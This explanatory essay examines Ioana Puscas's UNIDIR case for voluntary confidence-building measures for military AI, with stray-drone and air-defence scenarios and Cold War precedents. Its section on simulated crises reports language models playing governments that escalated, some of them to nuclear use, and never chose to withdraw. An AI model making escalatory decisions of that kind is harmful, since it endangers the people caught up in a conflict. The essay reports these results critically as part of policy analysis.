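# Ioana Puscas's case for confidence-building measures for military AI

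## What confidence-building measures are and which ones Puscas suggests for AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step that a state takes, alone or with others, to reduce mistrust, misreading and the risk of unintended war. The term dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and European governments agreed to notify each other of major military activities. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan missions, process battlefield data, identify targets and steer vehicles. If a drone's navigation software fails, the drone may drift across a border, and the neighbouring state has to decide quickly whether the intrusion was deliberate. Some researchers have asked whether CBMs could help with military AI too.

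Ioana Puscas works on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute in Geneva. She is a senior researcher in its Security and Technology Programme and, according to her UNIDIR profile, came there from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where she also worked on emerging technologies. UNIDIR (2026) lists her among the experts who briefed the UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, with CBMs for AI as her subject.

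Puscas makes her case in three papers. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022), she announced the project and explained why existing rules and talks left a gap. In *AI and International Security* (October 2023), she sorted the risks into a taxonomy, from flaws in the technology to its effects on conflict and the spread of weapons. She deliberately did not rank the risks or propose measures in that paper. In July 2024, in a second paper titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, she listed ten suggestions and put them to government delegates at a workshop.

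Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney had already proposed CBMs for military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre then set out a range of options in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Puscas credits this work and adds the risk taxonomy and the consultation of states.

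The project's scope widened between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 Puscas wrote only about military AI, and justified the project on the grounds that more work already dealt with the safety of civilian AI. By 2023 she was writing about AI and "international peace and security", and in 2024 she stated that the project covers more than military uses and more than any one class of weapon. The wider scope takes in matters that a paper on armies would miss, such as the use of AI to help design biological weapons. It also makes the question she puts to states in the 2024 report, "Build confidence about what exactly?", harder to answer.

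### How a CBM differs from a treaty

Puscas takes her definition from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which describes CBMs as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. Because they are planned, CBMs are in place before a crisis starts. An agreement on who calls whom and about what is a CBM, while a reassuring phone call that a leader improvises mid-crisis is useful but doesn't count as one.

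In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe arms control as agreement to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. CBMs, by contrast, need not limit how a state develops or adopts AI, as Puscas notes. States take part voluntarily and usually accept no legal duty. A state can adopt a CBM alone, with a rival or as part of a large group. Puscas also notes that CBMs do not address the root causes of a conflict. Two governments with a border dispute would still have it, but CBMs might keep them from going to war over it by mistake.

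States can adopt CBMs with or without a treaty. In the 2024 report, Puscas allows for unilateral measures but also writes that states must develop and apply the underlying procedures jointly for them to produce trust. A rival may not believe what a government publishes about its own good conduct, which limits the value of the unilateral measures on her list.

She divides CBMs into actions to take and actions to avoid, and splits the first group in two, which gives three kinds:

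- In a transparency measure, states share information, give notice of activities or admit visitors. A UN expert group on outer space, for example, recommended in 2013 that states give notice of planned spacecraft launches.
- In a cooperation measure, states set up contact points, consult each other or help each other build skills. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in 2016 to name contact points for cybersecurity.
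- In a constraint measure, states agree to limit or avoid a capability or a kind of behaviour. The Vienna Document of 1999, a European agreement, limits how many military activities with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three calendar years.

Puscas classes a measure as a constraint only if its original wording explicitly asks for restraint. Almost any promise to do something implies a promise not to do the opposite. A state that promises to announce its troop movements, for example, has in a sense promised not to move troops unannounced, but Puscas does not count such implied restraint. Under this definition, constraints have been the rarest kind of measure in multilateral talks, and states have accepted them more often in bilateral or regional deals.

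### What Puscas claims for them

Puscas's 2022 paper starts from the premise that a blanket ban on AI technologies is "both unfeasible and unrealistic", which she states briefly and does not defend. The premise is easy to accept because such a ban would be so broad, but for the same reason it does not rule out the narrower treaty that a number of states want. That treaty would cover lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though states still disagree on the definition.

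Puscas does not try to rule out a binding agreement. She writes that CBMs cannot replace arms-control treaties or other binding instruments, but they can clarify intent, help to manage risk and give armed forces a baseline of understanding for exercises and operations. In the 2023 taxonomy, she adds that CBMs would be without prejudice to any binding agreement that may emerge later. Someone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons could accept all of this and still worry that governments will adopt the voluntary measures and not pursue a treaty.

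Puscas treats two existing efforts as early forms of confidence-building. One is the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of state representatives assigned to one subject, adopted 11 guiding principles there. She thinks these have some weight, but they apply to a single class of weapons, and most military AI falls outside it. For example, software that sorts intelligence reports or plans supply routes doesn't select or engage targets.

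The other effort is the growing number of national AI strategies. A government that publishes one signals that it intends to build safe and reliable systems. In 2022 Puscas pointed out that most states had not published one and that few had one specific to defence. She also saw a deeper problem that more strategies would not solve: a state's high standards are less effective if its rivals do not share them, especially when competition pushes everyone to field systems quickly.

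In the 2024 report, Puscas argues more sharply that national strategies do not by themselves build trust among adversaries, open channels of communication or create a shared language of risk, and that they do not settle how states would handle an incident involving an AI-enabled system. In the example of the stray drone, the neighbour can learn from the owner's published strategy that the owner values reliability, but not whom to call or whether this particular drone has malfunctioned.

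Puscas argues that governments have work to do together that none of them can do alone, and that voluntary measures are a feasible way to begin it. She does not argue that CBMs would make military AI safe or restrain a state that wants a war.

### The ten suggestions

Puscas heads her list "Food for Thought". She writes that it is not prescriptive and does not necessarily reflect a position of UNIDIR. She offers it to give states something concrete to discuss and to help them find out how much cooperation they are comfortable with. The list is deliberately mixed, with some broad items, some narrow ones, and a few that would need only domestic action. She does not sort the measures by kind, but by her definitions three are mainly transparency measures, five are cooperation measures and two involve constraint. She warns that a measure's kind can change depending on how states carry it out.

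Puscas's first suggestion for transparency is that states without a national AI strategy should write one. They would commit to this publicly, and states would share what they have learned about drafting such documents. This makes sense as groundwork, even though Puscas has just explained what national strategies fail to do, because a government that has not worked out its own position has little to tell others. Drafters can now use UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* (2026), which cover technical, legal and political considerations.

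The next transparency measure concerns legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, in which a state checks whether its forces could lawfully use a weapon. States would publish general information about how they conduct these reviews, including the steps they follow and the departments or expert groups that take part, while withholding sensitive details. They could also fund training for reviewers. Puscas uses this example to show how a transparency measure can become a cooperative one when states go beyond publishing their methods and train another country's reviewers.

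Puscas suggests that states voluntarily publish best practices and lessons learned from testing and evaluating AI, but she does not specify how much they would have to disclose. Horowitz and Scharre were more specific in their earlier CNAS paper, which proposed that countries release details of their testing processes without revealing their systems' technical capabilities.

**Cooperation.** Puscas proposes that technical experts from different countries meet to work out common definitions and standards for AI safety. They could do this through working-level exchanges, perhaps with sessions on the risks of new applications, and could borrow from what civilian bodies have already agreed. A more ambitious option is a new international mechanism for safety questions, such as an intergovernmental forum, inside or outside the UN.

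Talks between armed forces would cover doctrine and rules of engagement, the instructions that tell soldiers when they may use force. Officers would meet at agreed intervals, such as once a year, and work through scenarios that might lead to escalation, including ones with autonomous weapons. Each side would explain its approach and share the results within its own institutions. The talks could also cover uses of AI other than weapons. Of the ten suggestions, this one most directly addresses the complaint about national strategies, because the people who would have to interpret the stray drone would meet the people who might have sent it.

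A state could fund more civilian-led research on AI safety and cybersecurity in universities and research centres, so that safety and security standards develop through open research. Several states together could promote Track II exchanges on these subjects, in which scientists or other experts talk without representing their governments. Topics Puscas suggests include incident reporting and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points.

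For non-proliferation, she suggests that governments strengthen their own controls against the spread of weapons and add assessments of the risks that AI creates. Together, they would also bring in experts and raise the subject in other disarmament bodies. For example, they could discuss AI's risks in the field of biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons. This suggestion would not have fitted easily into the military framing of 2022.

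The last item on the list is a new GGE devoted to CBMs for AI, which the UN General Assembly could establish. It would hold regular exchanges on set themes and discuss further measures. It is more a forum for negotiating CBMs than a specific measure, and a state could reasonably want several of the other nine without wanting this one.

**Constraint.** Puscas suggests that states identify the uses of AI that carry high or unacceptable risk and agree on principles for them. This could lead to a joint declaration, politically but not legally binding, in which states commit to keeping AI out of certain contexts or strictly limiting its use. In 2024 she does not specify the contexts. In the earlier framing paper, she gave nuclear operations as a possible case, citing Horowitz and Scharre, who proposed that nuclear powers agree to keep every launch decision under human control.

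The other constraint measure is a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It could set "rules of the road", draw red lines for deployment and describe ways to avoid unintended escalation. Of the voluntary measures, it is the closest to the subject of the treaty talks, because its red lines could forbid the same acts as a treaty and differ only in legal force.

Puscas's ten measures don't include a hotline, advance notice of deployments or inspection visits, although all three appear in the older arrangements she surveys earlier in the report. She mentions an incident-reporting mechanism only in passing, as an example of a single-purpose measure with which states might begin. The yearly military talks would help officers understand each other's systems in advance, but the neighbour would still need a hotline when the drone crossed the border.

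## Why military AI could lead states to misread each other, and whether these measures would help

Puscas does not set out her case as a formal argument, but it comes down to three premises:

1. Military AI makes unwanted clashes between states likelier, even when it works as designed.
2. Part of the danger lies in what rivals believe about each other's systems.
3. Voluntary information, contact and agreed limits can correct those beliefs or buy time.

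Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. If the danger came only from faulty software, for example, hiring engineers would help governments more than holding talks with rivals.

### How AI could start a clash nobody wants

In her 2023 taxonomy, Puscas separates the risks of the technology from the risks it poses to global security. The risks of the technology concern safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction. Safety risks are unintentional failures. For example, software trained on thousands of pictures of ships may still miss a ship in unusual weather. Cybersecurity risks come from attackers, who can make changes to an image of a stop sign that people don't notice but that cause software to read it as a yield sign. Interaction risks arise when operators trust a system too much or too little.

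The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Miscalculation is a decision based on a misreading of an adversary's behaviour or the military situation. Escalation is the widening or intensifying of a conflict, and proliferation is the spread of weapons or of AI that helps people make them. Software that misses ships in bad weather threatens peace only if someone acts on its output, so most of the argument concerns how AI affects military decisions, whether or not it malfunctions.

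AI may lead commanders to act on a false picture of events. Intelligence services use it to sift public sources, and Puscas cites an estimate that these sources account for 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many countries. Anyone who floods them with fabricated material can distort what analysts report. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also summarise intelligence and propose courses of action, and a company demonstrated battle-management software that uses them in April 2023. A polished map or summary looks just as convincing when it is wrong. Drawing on an interview with the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, Puscas suggests that intelligence reports for senior leaders may need to state whether AI produced them.

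Operators may also trust a machine that is wrong. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. The crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, the displays were confusing, and their training was inadequate for such a complex system. Earlier training had shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody fixed the problem or taught crews about it. This is the best evidence in the taxonomy because it describes a real event, and it suggests that a person with a veto may have little real control. But the Patriots hit friendly aircraft, so the case doesn't show how a rival would have reacted.

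If both sides field autonomous weapons, the weapons may respond to each other faster than people can follow, and a small error may grow before any commander understands it or can step in. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that drones can keep operating when they lose their radio link, but Horowitz and Scharre point out in their CNAS paper that leaders who had just agreed to a ceasefire would then be unable to recall those drones. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought after the treaty ending the War of 1812 because the news had not reached the armies.

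AI can make a crisis worse without malfunctioning. Forces from rival states often meet in disputed areas but rarely go to war. Puscas argued in 2022 that this is partly because commanders usually look for a way to avoid escalation. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which an officer understands and can apply to a situation nobody foresaw. They wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not do this. Language models can now interpret such broad instructions, so the concern is now whether a machine would weigh defending territory against avoiding war as an officer would.

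These paths can lead to accidental or inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, an unintended malfunction, misstep or misuse widens a conflict, as when a drone's navigation fails and it strays off course. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as a provocation. For example, a government might send autonomous boats into disputed waters because it thinks boats without crews are less provocative, while its neighbour takes them for the start of a blockade. Puscas cites research suggesting that governments see some technologies as more escalatory than others even when the effects are similar. Better testing could keep the drone on course, but it would not prevent the misunderstanding over the boats, because they work as intended. To prevent that, the two governments would need to have discussed what each regards as a provocation.

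If an autonomous weapon fires on a border patrol, the patrol's government can't easily tell whether leaders ordered the attack, the software malfunctioned, or the software followed a rule its owners now regret. Governments have the same trouble interpreting the acts of human soldiers, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge, but with autonomous systems it is less certain that any person intended the act.

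AI adds new ways for a clash to begin, but it may not make clashes more likely overall, because it could also prevent some. Horowitz and Scharre point out that better intelligence analysis might make military strength easier to judge and so defuse some conflicts early. In most incidents, people would still decide how to respond. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been relatively rare and concedes that some of the worst cases remain speculative to some extent. That rarity is only partly reassuring, because it may be largely because of human caution, and faster systems would leave less time for it.

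### What simulated crises add

Researchers have had language models play governments to try to find out how AI would behave in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about controlling this kind of behaviour, describes an earlier experiment with five commercially available models. In each game, eight copies of a model played countries with different identities and histories. The games began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack and ran for 14 simulated days. Players chose from 27 set options, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. Escalation rose at first with every model in every scenario, and no model brought it down by the end of a game. All the models tended towards arms races and were prone to sudden jumps in escalation, even to nuclear weapons. The researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict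 these decisions.

The concern persists with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about their opponents, but the taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating to nuclear use. All-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give in. Under acute pressure the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. This resembles the decision-maker Puscas fears, one that does not look for a way out.

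These results should not be read as a forecast. The models played heads of government and nobody could overrule them, whereas a real leader would more likely receive a model's advice alongside that of ministers and generals. The models had no information about each other beyond what the game supplied, and no lives were at stake. Different options or instructions might also have changed their behaviour. *AI Arms and Influence* itself states that the value of such simulations depends on calibrating them against known patterns of human reasoning.

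Games between models also can't show what officers do with AI advice, which is the more immediate question for armed forces. An officer might reject a model's call for a strike, or might follow it because the model has been right all week. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggested in 2023 that people who know least about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little tend to trust it too much, and the bias levels off among those who know a lot. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to over-trust a system.

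The simulations therefore support a narrow version of the first premise. Language models can favour escalation when they make the decisions, so a government should not assume that an AI adviser will be as cautious as a diplomat. The simulations don't measure how likely a real war is.

### What rivals believe about each other's systems

Horowitz and Scharre argue that military strength may become harder to judge as it moves into software, which raises the risk of miscalculation. A government can count its neighbour's tanks from a satellite but can't see a software update that makes them more dangerous, so it may overestimate or underestimate its neighbour's strength.

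Puscas is most concerned about overestimation. A rival may overestimate how good a state's AI is, or misjudge what the state uses it for, and this creates extra pressure. This can happen before AI is in any weapon, because investment alone may make a rival feel vulnerable. In her example, a state comes to believe that advanced conventional weapons could destroy the nuclear forces it relies on to retaliate. It might then change its doctrine to allow limited nuclear use against an opponent with stronger conventional forces. That change would be just as dangerous if the state had overestimated those weapons.

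Fear of falling behind can also make the weapons less reliable. If each side expects the other to field AI first, both have a reason to cut testing short, and both end up with the unreliable systems they were worried about. Horowitz and Scharre describe this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. Because these beliefs can lead to accidents, even a government that cares only about technical safety has a reason to talk to its rivals.

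The evidence that states may overestimate a rival's AI is weaker than the evidence that people trust machines too much. Puscas supports the claim with an expert interview but cites no case in which a state acted on such a mistake. These mistakes are plausible, and other weapons have raised similar fears, but nobody has shown how much they affect military decisions about AI.

A harder problem is that the fear may be well founded. Suppose a state worries that its rival's AI can track its missile submarines. If the AI can, the rival has little reason to admit it, and an honest disclosure would make matters worse by confirming the worry. The state might then put its remaining missiles on higher alert. If the AI can't, the rival may prefer to say nothing, since the exaggerated fear helps to deter an attack.

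*AI Arms and Influence* offers a small hint that two governments will not necessarily calm down once they believe each other. In its simulated crises, conflict sped up when both sides found each other highly credible. Those crises involved AI models threatening each other in a nuclear game, which is very different from officials exchanging notes on software testing.

The objection does not defeat the measures on Puscas's list, because the transparency measures mostly concern procedures, not what a state's best systems can do. Sharing information about procedures could ease a rival's fear that a system is unreliable or that nobody controls it, which would benefit both sides. It does little to ease the fear that a system works too well. A state with that fear needs a limit on how its rival uses the system, and will want some assurance that the rival is respecting that limit.

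Horowitz and Scharre point out that even openness about procedures carries a risk, because a rival who learns to test AI better will field AI that works better in war. A government would have to judge whether unreliable enemy weapons endanger it more than effective ones. Keeping the information general, as Horowitz and Scharre suggest, helps the rival less but also reassures it less.

In 2022 Puscas listed deception among the common problems of confidence-building measures, along with selective implementation and policy changes after shifts in domestic politics. In the 2024 report, Puscas adds that honest mistakes can also do harm. Officials who are short of time, or whose agencies have not coordinated, may submit a declaration that conflicts with public information, and readers abroad may then trust the whole process less. Openness can therefore correct a false belief only when the information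 is accurate and the rival has some reason to accept it.

### When a drone strays across a border

In her 2024 report, Puscas asks which measures could address which risks but leaves the answer to states. She does not match measures to the incident scenarios in her taxonomy, so the matching that follows is not hers.

In one of Puscas's scenarios, a state uses a drone to track movement along a highly contested border, in a landscape cluttered with mountains, lakes and settlements. Engineers have trained the drone's navigation software on footage from real and simulated flights so that it can find its way by camera if someone jams or fakes the satellite signal. The vision software fails at a time of high tension and the drone crosses the border. The neighbouring state may respond immediately with force.

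If the owner had announced in advance that surveillance drones would patrol its side of the border that week, the neighbour's radar crew would have an innocent explanation for the crossing. Horowitz and Scharre propose sharing this kind of information about deployments in disputed areas. But a state may not want to announce a mission to watch its neighbour. Notice also wouldn't prove that the crossing was an error, since an owner who wanted to probe the neighbour's defences could announce a routine patrol as cover.

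A contact point would let the owner explain, provided it knows that something has gone wrong. If the software places the drone on the correct side of the border, the operators may see nothing unusual until the neighbour calls them. Either state therefore has to be able to call the other and reach someone who can find out quickly which aircraft are in the air. Participants at the 2024 workshop raised the idea of a mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour, which would suit this case well. The owner could also back up its explanation by turning the drone round or, if it has lost control, by telling the neighbour that it will not treat shooting the drone down as an attack.

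Agreed incident rules would help even if nobody answered the phone. The two states could settle in advance that a drone which loses its position turns back or broadcasts a distress signal, and that the other side warns and tracks it before firing. Horowitz and Scharre propose an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They see an advantage in rules about conduct because a neighbour can watch what the drone does even though it can't inspect the drone's code. But a drone that fails to detect that it has lost its position will not turn back, so engineers would have to tie the rule to something the drone can still detect, such as a mismatch between its camera images and its satellite position.

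The states could also keep autonomous drones out of a strip along the border, wide enough that a drone could drift some distance off course without crossing the border. Horowitz and Scharre suggest off-limits areas but warn that agreement is hardest in the places most at risk, because a government may think that staying out weakens its territorial claim.

Together these measures could help significantly in the case of the stray drone. One surveillance aircraft poses a limited threat, so a person on the other side can usually safely wait a few minutes before deciding how to respond. Being notified makes waiting seem reasonable, and a call gives that person information to base the decision on. The measures won't help if the neighbour wants a pretext or has set its air defences to fire automatically.

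### When an air-defence system mistakes a glare for a missile

In another scenario, an air-defence system protecting a military base uses AI to process gigabytes of sensor data in real time. Its software mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. The system responds within eight seconds of detecting a threat, so it automatically begins to launch interceptors. Other states' early-warning systems identify the interceptors as an incoming threat, and their governments may order a counter-attack.

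No call could arrive in time to stop the launch, because in eight seconds an officer could hardly establish that the threat was false, let alone reach a foreign counterpart. Telling other states that the base has an automatic system might help them interpret what they see, but it would not stop the interceptors either. Puscas concedes more generally that in a conflict where AI systems respond at speed, the fighting may move too fast for attempts to de-escalate to keep up. To prevent the launch, states would have to rely on testing standards or limits they had agreed beforehand.

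Testing standards could require developers to try the system against glare, flocks of birds and other harmless things that might resemble a missile. That would catch some errors but not all, because software of this kind tends to fail in conditions its developers did not think of, and real missile attacks are too rare to supply much training data. Puscas also notes that experts do not yet agree on how best to test AI that keeps learning. Two states could follow the same standard in good faith and still have a system launch an interceptor when there is no missile.

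A limit on automatic fire would address the problem more directly. States could require a person to approve every launch, but a real missile may leave no time for approval, and few governments would accept that risk to a base under threat. Instead, they might give an operator a few seconds to veto the system's decision. The Patriot crews had ten seconds, more than this entire scenario allows, and still shot down friendly aircraft. A narrower rule has a better chance. States could leave automatic fire switched off unless they had other grounds to expect an attack. The glare would then be harmless on a quiet day but still dangerous in a crisis, when the system was on and everyone was nervous.

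A hotline could still help after the launch. The other governments have to decide whether the interceptors are the start of an attack, and if people make that decision and have several minutes to do so, the state that launched them can call to explain. This works only if every state in the chain keeps people in charge of its response, because if the next system also fires within seconds, the call will again come too late.

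Puscas also describes an extreme case in which a state launches rockets as a test, and another state's autonomous platform, whose software attackers have corrupted, classifies this as the start of a nuclear attack and launches a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and Scharre propose the obvious limit, a pledge that humans will make every nuclear launch decision. They acknowledge that some states might want automatic retaliation in case a first strike kills their leaders. They also think that cheating would do little harm to the other parties, since most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice. By the same reasoning, the pledge would change little of what those states do, though it could reassure others and make a later change of policy more awkward.

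Competition makes it hard for states to agree on limits to the speed of military AI. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. A state that slows its own systems puts itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not do the same. Voluntary measures are therefore easier to adopt for the drone, whose owner gives up very little by answering a phone, than for the air-defence system, whose owner may have to give up some protection.

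Puscas recommends that states work through concrete scenarios together in table-top exercises. In an exercise based on the glare scenario, officers would soon have to tell each other how many seconds their systems allow before firing and who can stop the systems. Some governments would probably consider that too sensitive to share.

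## What earlier agreements suggest about measures for AI

Rival governments have shared sensitive military information before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of missile launches that might look like an attack, and European armies invited foreign officers to watch their exercises. Puscas draws on these agreements and on newer ones for biology, space and cyberspace to show what kinds of measures states have accepted. She does not try to judge how well each one worked, so most of the evidence of their effectiveness comes from other authors.

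### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The two governments signed the hotline agreement the following June, and Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The line connected teletype machines, not telephones. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the two sides preferred writing because a phone call could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts or mistranslation.

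Soviet and American leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Arab states that Moscow supported. They exchanged 20 messages in six days. President Lyndon Johnson used several to assure Moscow that the United States also wanted a ceasefire. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. The US State Department's account, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, is more favourable and describes how the United States used the line during the war to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements. Both accounts can be right, because leaders can use a hotline to explain themselves or to threaten each other.

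Simon and Simon add that neither side used the line during the three weeks of growing crisis before the war. They also found that once the two governments did use it, messages travelled faster than diplomats could gather the information needed to answer them, which made the line a poor channel for negotiation. The governments used it again in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but it is hard to judge how much it helped then because scholars have ready access only to the 1967 messages.

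For military AI, the most useful part of this record is the explanation of fleet movements, because the owner of a stray drone would also need to explain one event quickly, without negotiating anything. But the other side still has to answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports one researcher's explanation that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake, while American officers put more weight on avoiding escalation. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis.

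A second US-Soviet agreement, from 1971, left less room for hesitation by specifying some of the situations in which the two sides would use the hotline. States could do the same for AI by agreeing, for example, that a state that loses control of an armed drone near a border must send a message at once. An officer who followed such a rule would have less reason to fear blame for making contact.

### Rules at sea and limits on exercises

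The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by American and Soviet warships. It also gave the two navies ways to communicate their movements and required regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre refer to its "perceived success" in reducing the risk of unwanted escalation but give no figures for incidents before and after. The United States and China signed comparable agreements in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft have continued. Good rules are therefore not enough if commanders or their governments see an advantage in risky behaviour.

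Border agreements between China and India had more mixed results. They did not prevent deadly clashes in the Himalayas in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths. A measure can therefore limit a clash that it fails to prevent. Soldiers can hold back in a fight because they know the custom, but engineers would have to build that restraint into an autonomous weapon beforehand.

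In Europe, states began with modest promises and strengthened them over time. Thirty-five states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and invite observers, all voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable through on-site inspections and tied limits on troop numbers to advance notice. The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the inspections and added a yearly exchange of military information. By 1999 it also limited how many large exercises a state could hold in one year and over three years.

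This history supports Puscas's suggestion that measures for AI could grow step by step. But the move from voluntary notice to verification took 11 years, and relations between the blocs had begun to improve after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The early measures may have helped to build trust, but they were not the only reason for the progress.

The Vienna Document did not stop Russia, a participant, from invading Ukraine. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, expects no update covering AI soon because the war has eroded trust. CBMs cannot prevent a deliberate invasion, so the war is weak evidence against using them to avoid accidents. But it shows that even a system with inspections and decades of practice can stop developing when relations collapse.

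### Forms, launches and contact points

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), states fill in forms about their laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Other members can then check whether a worrying activity has an innocent explanation. Puscas calls the filings "rather scant and inconsistent". Some governments lack trained staff, but she reports that unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Even states that file may declare no major changes while their biotechnology industry advances rapidly. Honest errors add to the confusion.

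Critics have also warned that scientific advances may make the questions on the forms outdated. A yearly form on military AI would become outdated even faster, since a developer can replace a model several times between filings. States could reduce this problem by reporting important changes as they happen. Neither this nor training officials would help with governments that do not want to report at all.

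In 2013, a UN expert group agreed on a report about outer space that separates measures about capabilities from measures about behaviour. The report also contains a test for any proposed measure. States first ask who should carry it out, what it involves, why it is worth doing, and when and how to do it. They then ask similar questions about verification, including who could confirm that a state had kept its promise and what that state would have to show.

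Puscas reproduces the test but does not apply it to her own list. Her suggestion that states publish lessons from testing AI would pass only part of it. If a defence ministry published a document every year, outsiders could confirm that it exists, but not that engineers follow its methods or used them on the drone at the border. A rule that lost drones must turn back would do better, because the neighbour's radar crew could see whether they did.

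After agreement on the 2013 report, governments spent a long time trying to settle on plans for implementing it, and the process stalled. They wanted others to be open but also wanted to protect their own secrets. Companies with satellites to protect began to define best practices themselves, which Puscas calls "unofficial CBMs".

States have made more progress on cybersecurity, where much is also invisible from outside. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016. These cover contact points and the reporting of software vulnerabilities. Because states disagreed about terms, they also agreed to share lists of their own terminology, with a common glossary as a longer-term goal.

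States at the UN have worked on a global directory of contact points. A UN expert group recommended naming contacts at the policy, diplomatic and technical levels, and a later working group proposed regular meetings and table-top exercises to practise using the directory. An AI incident would call for the same mix of contacts, since a diplomat can reassure a neighbouring state but may need an engineer to find out what a drone is doing.

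Puscas reports that many cybersecurity specialists see the cyber measures as existing technical standards under another name. Horowitz and Scharre argue that disagreement over definitions and some countries' wish to avoid limits have held back effective norms in cyberspace. The cyber precedent is therefore more encouraging for contact points than for limits on what states do.

### Where AI differs

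AI is harder to inspect than tanks, which can be counted, because it is general-purpose software. Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the computer or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile. An armoured vehicle that steers itself may look the same as one that does not. Access to the software might not be enough either, because even developers often cannot tell how a model arrived at an output, as Romansky (2025) points out in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*.

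Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle with AI than it was with tanks. A state that let rivals examine its software could reveal weaknesses they could exploit, and an inspector who copied the software would gain some of the capability. Miotto therefore considers such inspections unlikely.

Romansky argues that CBMs can work without verification if they focus on behaviour and communication. The hotline supports this, since neither side had to inspect anything to use it. The rules at sea do too, because a captain could see what the other ship was doing. The BWC forms are a reason for caution about measures that rely on written declarations. Unverified measures are most promising where the other side can see the result or where a state would gain little by lying.

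Companies lead much of the development of AI, whereas Cold War governments negotiated about forces under their own command. A defence ministry may not fully understand a model it buys, and the supplier may change the model for commercial reasons. Governments would need companies to supply information and perhaps to accept duties in their contracts. The experience with satellites suggests that companies will cooperate when accidents threaten their own investments, but they have less reason to reassure a foreign army.

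AI also has no treaty for CBMs to support. The BWC forms support a ban, so members know they are meant to show that they are not making biological weapons. But neither the hotline nor the OSCE's cyber measures depended on an earlier treaty. Without a treaty, it is harder for states to decide what to report, but they can still name a contact for other states to call.

At UNIDIR's 2024 workshop, some participants said the lack of an agreed definition of AI could be an obstacle to CBMs. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. That reply works well for measures tied to visible events. States can give notice of a rocket launch without agreeing whether its cargo is a weapon, and they can report a stray drone without agreeing whether its software counts as AI. The reply works less well for a promise to keep AI out of certain military decisions,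 because each government could exempt its own systems by defining AI narrowly.

### Proposals modelled on these precedents

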